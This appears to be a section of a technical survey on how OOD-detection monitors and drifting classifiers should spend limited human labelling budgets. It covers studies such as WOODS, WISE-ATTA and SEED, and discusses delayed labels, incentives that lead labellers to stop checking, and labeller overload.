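The active monitors described so far send the labeller every input they reject, because those inputs are the most likely to be unknown. The labeller's time is limited, and research since 2022 suggests that whether these are also the most useful inputs to label depends on what the labels are for. It also shows that much can go wrong when labellers are late, careless or overloaded.

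### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) train a detector on the unlabelled inputs that a classifier accumulates in use. Their method, WOODS, needs these inputs, which mix known and unknown classes, and labelled examples of the known classes. Training minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts as known, while keeping false alarms on the labelled examples and classification errors below set limits.

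The equation that Liu and colleagues used in 2018 shows why this works. Suppose 10% of the mixture is unknown and two detectors each accept 95% of known inputs. The known inputs that each detector accepts then make up 85.5% of the mixture. If one detector accepts 90.5% of the mixture and the other 86.5%, they accept 50% and 10% of the unknowns respectively. The detector that accepts less of the mixture is better, and the developer can see this without knowing how many unknowns there are. Without the limit on false alarms, rejecting everything would be the best solution.

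The signal weakens when unknowns are rare. If they made up 1% of the mixture, the same two detectors would differ by only 0.4 percentage points. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tested WOODS on plant diseases and calls the assumptions of WOODS the most realistic of any method in the study, but unknowns made up half of the study's mixture.

WOODS can also mistake changed appearance for a new class. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a mixture of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% house numbers. It accepted 2.1% of the house numbers, but it classified only 53% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 75% for an ordinary classifier. With two other kinds of unknown, it classified 77% and 83% of the noisy images correctly, better than the ordinary classifier, so its accuracy on noisy images depends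 on which unknowns are in the mixture.

### Labelling part of the mixture

A person can tell a noisy image of a frog from an image of a house number, so Bai and colleagues ask people to label a small part of the mixture. The labeller gives each selected image a known class or marks it as unknown. The noisy images of known classes then help train the classifier, and the unknowns help train a separate detector.

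They select images in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled known images.
2. For each image in the mixture, treat the classifier's prediction as correct and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how training on that image would change the network.
3. Subtract the average gradient of the labelled known images.
4. Find the direction in which these differences are largest over the whole mixture, and score each image by the squared length of its difference along that direction.

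For example, if the direction is the horizontal axis, an image with a difference of (3, 1) scores 9 and one with a difference of (0.5, 2) scores 0.25.

The researchers compared three ways of using the scores to choose 100 images, using textures as the unknowns. The threshold in the table is the score below which 95% of known images fall.

| Images chosen | Ordinary known | Noisy known | Unknown | FPR95 |
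| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| highest scores | 0 | 57 | 43 | 22.2% |
| half highest, half nearest the threshold | 25 | 51 | 24 | 36.2% |
| nearest the threshold | 44 | 50 | 6 | 41.7% |

Selective sampling requests labels for inputs whose classification is uncertain. Here, few unknowns fell in the uncertain region near the threshold, and six examples were too few to train a good detector.

AHA, which Bai, Zhang and Nowak also introduced in 2024, instead searches for the range of scores where images of unknown classes and images of known classes whose appearance has changed are about equally common, and asks for labels there. The aim is to learn to tell the two groups apart, since a detector should reject the unknown classes and a classifier should name the known ones.

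More labels helped Bai and colleagues up to a point. FPR95 fell from 22.2% with 100 labels to 7.5% with 500, 4.9% with 1,000 and 3.6% with 2,000. With 1,000 labels, they also compared their score with other ways of choosing:

| Images chosen by | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| gradient score | 4.9% |
| small gap between the top two classes | 6.4% |
| high entropy (probability spread over many classes) | 8.2% |
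| low top probability | 8.4% |
| random choice | 9.5% |
| energy score | 10.9% |

Labelling the images selected by the energy score, a standard detector, worked slightly worse than labelling images at random. The test favoured random choice because a tenth of the mixture was unknown, a share that is rare in practice. Labelling 1,000 random images would find about 100 unknowns at that share, but only about five if the share were 0.5%.

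The test unknowns also came from the same collection as the labelled ones. Lee and Kang showed how much of a detector's improvement can disappear on a new collection, so the FPR95 would probably be higher than 3.6% for a kind of unknown that nobody has labelled.

### Two years of internet-device traffic

Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, studied labelling over a much longer period. Their classifier identifies household devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, from network traffic. It learned 21 device types from three months of traffic in late 2021 and then classified about 3.4 million connections over the next two years. Software updates and other changes altered how the devices behaved, and the classifier became less accurate from mid-2022.

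Each connection has 22 measurements, such as the number of packets and the time between them. The detector learns which values of each measurement are common for each device type. It flags a connection if any measurement has a value that is rare for the predicted type. The rare values of each measurement together have a probability of at most 1%. If the measurements were independent, this rule would flag about 20% of connections even without a change in behaviour. Without updates, the detector caught 77% of misclassified connections over the two years, but it also flagged about half of the correctly classified ones.

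The researchers then updated the classifier and the detector every week. The average F-measure was 0.917 when they labelled the connections that the detector flagged, and 0.965 when they labelled random connections at the detector's alarm rate.

Azizi and colleagues explain the difference using the Google Nest Mini, a speaker whose traffic changed at the end of July 2022. The classifier's F-measure for the speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in one week, then to 0.389 the next, despite the new labels. The flagged connections came from only some of the new traffic patterns, so the new labels included no examples of the others. Randomly chosen connections covered the new patterns more evenly.

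This comparison is inconclusive because the label budgets were unequal. A detector that learned only from connections it had flagged soon flagged fewer, and its labels covered 2.7% of the traffic, while the random labels covered 10.2%. Some of the improvement may come from having almost four times as many labels.

In a stricter test, the budget was 0.1% of each week's traffic, or about 33 connections.

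| Connections labelled | Weekly number | Share labelled | F-measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random | full budget | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| random | rises with the number of alarms | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| random | varies at random | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| lowest confidence | full budget | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| lowest confidence for each predicted device | slightly over budget | 0.123% | 0.891 |

With equal budgets, labelling randomly chosen examples beat labelling the least confident predictions by 0.012. The gap is small but about three times the variation between repeated runs. None of the strategies tested involved labelling the flagged connections themselves, so there is still no direct comparison of that approach with the others at equal budgets.

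Azizi and colleagues conclude that a detector should decide how many connections to label each week but not choose which ones. The table supports this only weakly. Adjusting the number to the alarms worked better than varying it at random, but it also used 65% more labels. A constant rate of 0.083% would have been a fairer comparison.

All 21 device types were known from the start, so the study does not test the discovery of new classes. If a new device produced one in every 1,000 connections, labelling 33 random connections a week would yield an example about once every 30 weeks.

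### Finding unknowns, retraining and measuring errors

The studies differ in their conclusions partly because they use labels for different purposes. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs and 50 near unknowns, a monitor raised 79 alarms, 32 of them correct, and accepted the other 18 unknowns. The table shows what 50 labels would achieve.

| 50 labels spent on | Unknowns found, on average | What the labels measure |
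| --- | --- | --- |
| random alarms | 20 | alarm precision |
| random inputs from the whole stream | 2.5 | how common unknowns are, and the classifier's accuracy |
| random accepted inputs | 1 | how many unknowns the monitor accepts |

Alarms are by far the best source of inputs to label if the aim is to find unknowns, but measuring how many unknowns the monitor missed still requires an audit sample.

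For retraining, the labels need to cover all the kinds of input that the classifier or detector will receive. In *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proved that an anomaly score ranks all the unlabelled inputs correctly if three conditions hold. First, the labels cover the data closely enough that every unlabelled input is within a distance δ of a labelled input of the same class, anomalous or normal. Second, the score changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Third, every labelled anomaly scores at least 2δλ higher than every labelled normal input.

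An unlabelled anomaly can score at most δλ less than the labelled anomaly near it, and an unlabelled normal input can score at most δλ more than its labelled neighbour. A gap of 2δλ between the scores of labelled anomalies and labelled normal inputs is therefore enough to keep the unlabelled ones in order. With δ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the required gap is 2. If better coverage reduces δ to 0.1, a gap of 0.4 is enough.

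Inputs chosen at random for labelling tend to come from where data are dense, so rare kinds of input can be missed. Choosing inputs near the boundary between normal and anomalous covers only that area. Li, Qiu and colleagues therefore choose inputs one at a time and favour those far from everything already chosen. The theorem assumes a labelled example near every anomaly, so it guarantees nothing about kinds of anomaly that appear later.

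Inputs chosen this way include too many unusual ones to show directly how common anomalies are. Li, Qiu and colleagues correct for this by weighting each labelled anomaly by how common its score is in all the data, divided by how common that score is among the labelled inputs. If a range of scores contains 2% of all inputs but 20% of the labelled ones, each anomaly found there counts as a tenth of an anomaly. The estimate is right on average if the scores of the chosen inputs are independent and the score alone determines whether an input is an anomaly. They describe both assumptions as approximations.

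Weighting can't help a monitor that labels only its alarms, because it has no accepted inputs to weight.

### When to ask

A system with a limited number of labels must also spread its requests over time. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studied image classifiers that adapt continuously to changes in appearance, such as from photographs to sketches. After each batch of 64 images, the system adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. This needs no labels, but small errors can build up, so the system also requests one label in some batches to correct the network.

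Their method, also called WISE-ATTA, requests a label when a batch contains many confident predictions compared with recent batches. Huzaifa and colleagues reason that a label helps more when the network is already performing fairly well. The method chooses the image in the batch for which the network's current prediction differs most from that of a running average of its recent versions. The prediction for such an image is still changing, so a correction is more likely to have an effect.

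The method paces itself by adjusting how selective it is:

current rate = planned rate + (labels planned so far − labels used so far) ÷ 50

If the plan is one label for every two batches and the method has used 55 labels in 100 batches, it is five labels ahead. Its rate then drops from 0.5 to 0.4, so it requests a label only if the batch ranks in the top 40% of recent ones. If the method falls more than one label behind plan, it requests a label whatever the batch's rank.

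With this budget, the method's timing of its labels reduced the error rate by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points compared with spacing them evenly. Having any labels made more difference than their timing. On sketches, one label for every 320 images reduced a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. The method used more of its labels early in the stream, when the change in appearance was new to the network.

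These tests contain no unknown classes. A batch full of unknowns would probably produce few confident predictions, so the timing rule would make the method less likely to request a label when a new class appeared. The updates that need no labels would also make the network more confident in its wrong answers.

### Monthly budgets for malware

Malware detectors face constant change too, because attackers rewrite their programs and ordinary software gets new features. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month. They cite an estimate that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, so the largest budget would take one analyst about three working days.

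The methods they compared choose samples differently. CADE (2021) measures distances in a learned feature space and sends programs that lie far from the training data to the analyst. HCL (2023) arranges its feature space by malware family as well as by whether a program is malicious, and selects the programs with the highest loss.

SEED measures each new program's average distance to stored examples of harmless software and of malware. The researchers first tried labelling the farthest programs, as a detector of unknowns would. Most were harmless, probably because harmless programs are more common and also change over time. Training on them biased the classifier towards calling programs harmless. SEED therefore selects the closest programs for labelling, half of them close to harmless software and half close to malware.

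The table gives results with 100 labels a month. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve for malware, averaged over the later months. The second column shows how much of the earlier data had labels.

| Method | Earlier data labelled | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) | APIGraph (Android) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCL | 100% | 0.795 | 0.879 | 0.958 |
| HCL | 20% | 0.613 | 0.780 | 0.948 |
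| SEED | 20% | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |

When the earlier data had few labels, SEED was clearly better than HCL on two of the three collections. But the methods also train differently, so the table does not show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of samples. Labelling more samples each month did little to improve SEED's scores. On BODMAS it scored 0.793 with 50 labels a month and 0.777 with 200, a difference within the variation between runs.

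The classifier's only two classes, "harmless" and "malware", are both known. A new family of malware is a change within a known class, so labelling familiar-looking programs can be a sensible way to keep the boundary between the two classes up to date. This strategy would be poor at finding an unknown class, whose members are more likely to be among the distant programs that SEED does not select.

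### Late and unreliable labels

Most of these experiments use existing dataset labels as the answers and assume that each answer arrives immediately. Huzaifa and colleagues also tested delayed labels. On sketches, with one label for every two batches, their vision transformer had an error of 58.0% when labels arrived immediately. With a delay of 50 batches, or 3,200 images, the error was 67.9%, slightly worse than with no labels. With a delay of 200 batches, it was 93.0%.

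When a label arrives late, the network has changed since the system chose the image, and Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that correcting the network with that label can then do harm. The error still reached 89.9% with evenly spaced labels. The type of network mattered more. For a ResNet-50 on the same images, the longest delay raised the error only from 64.6% to 66.2%.

Waiting can also improve labels. Malware researchers often take labels from VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and these verdicts can change for months after a new program appears. SEED trains repeatedly on stored old examples, so one wrong label can harm training many times. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore propose waiting one, three or eleven months before storing a newly labelled program. A monitor that has to react quickly to a new class can't wait that long.

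### Why labellers stop checking

Many labelling tools show the labeller a suggestion from an AI model. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analysed what this does to effort. In their model, the suggestion is wrong with probability p, and a labeller who makes an effort corrects a wrong suggestion with probability q. The final label is then correct with probability

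1 − p(1 − q)

If a labeller earns $1 for each correct label, careful checking adds at most 10 cents to the expected pay per label when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at most 1 cent when it is wrong 1% of the time. A labeller who needs at least 5 cents to make checking worth the effort would check in the first case but accept the AI's suggestion in the second. To make checking worthwhile again, the employer would have to pay $5 per correct label.

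Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on correct answers, the cost of keeping labellers at a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds whether the rule pays for each label, for random spot checks or for agreement with other labellers.

Audit samples are especially vulnerable to this problem. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, about 1,760 audit labels would find only two or three unknowns. A labeller who confirmed all of the classifier's answers would rarely be wrong about whether an input was known, but would hide every miss the audit is meant to find.

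This would also undermine the guarantee that Vishwakarma and colleagues proved, which assumes correct labels. Suppose a monitor rejects 360 of 400 unknowns and accepts 40, a false-acceptance rate of 10%. Auditing a fifth of the accepted inputs selects about 8 of the 40. If the labeller recognises only 4 of those as unknown, and each counts five times because a fifth of the inputs were audited, the estimated rate is 20 ÷ (360 + 20), or about 5%. The monitor would appear to be close to a 5% limit while accepting twice as many unknowns as allowed.

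The solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant some tasks with a wrong suggestion and pay a bonus for correcting them. The reward for effort then depends on how many tasks are planted, not on how often the AI is wrong. In their simplest example, effort costs e²/2 and corrects a share e of the errors. A labeller who cares only about average pay chooses

e = share of planted tasks × bonus

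If 5% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 10 (20 times the cost of full effort), the labeller corrects half of all wrong suggestions, however rare they are. This works only if the labeller can't recognise the planted tasks.

For a monitor, the planted tasks could be confirmed examples of unknown classes mixed into the audit sample. They would also show how often the labeller misses an unknown, so the monitor could correct its estimate. But the planted examples would have to come from unknown classes that someone has already found, and a labeller may recognise those more easily than new ones.

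Careless checking has causes besides pay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more often if they see it before forming their own view. After many routine approvals, they stop paying close attention. Much of this evidence comes from people supervising AI agents rather than labelling images, but labellers checking an audit sample also see a long series of cases in which the system is nearly always right. Hiding the classifier's prediction until the labeller has answered should make them less likely to simply agree with it, but it would slow the work.

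### Overload and AI labellers

At 80 labels a day, one person would need a full day to label the 79 alarms from 1,000 inputs in the earlier example. The audit method needs more labels per input. For 10,000 inputs, it would require about 1,760 labels for accepted inputs and 1,210 for rejected ones, or 37 days of work.

Demand for labels also rises when something new appears, so labels can arrive late when the system has most to learn from them. Suppose a monitor handles 1,000 scans a day and rejects 5% of known inputs and 64% of near unknowns. With no unknowns, it raises 50 alarms a day, which one person who can label 80 scans a day can manage. If a new disease then makes up 10% of scans, the monitor raises 109 alarms a day and the backlog grows by 29 a day. After ten days, 290 scans are waiting, and a newly flagged scan waits more than three days for a label.

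Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue. When a monitor raises too many alarms for reviewers to label, they could label a random sample. This would give an unbiased estimate of alarm precision, but the inputs left out of the sample would have to be handled safely in some other way.

Labels can also come from an AI model instead of a person. CEMA, a method from 2024, gets them from a stronger "teacher" model. In the comparison by Huzaifa and colleagues, a vision transformer adapted with CEMA had an average error of 59.2% over three collections: artistic renditions, sketches, and natural images that ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. Methods that used true labels had errors between 56.6% and 58.2%, and methods without labels between 61.4% and 77.6%. The methods differ in other ways too, but the teacher's labels seem to provide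 much of the benefit of true ones.

Letting a classifier label its own new data is riskier, because it then trains on its own mistakes. Amalapuram and colleagues note this danger in two earlier security systems, INSOMNIA and DroidEvolver.

All of these tests use classes that the models have already learned. A larger model can often name things missing from a small classifier's list, but it may label a disease that is new to medicine as a known one, as the classifier did.
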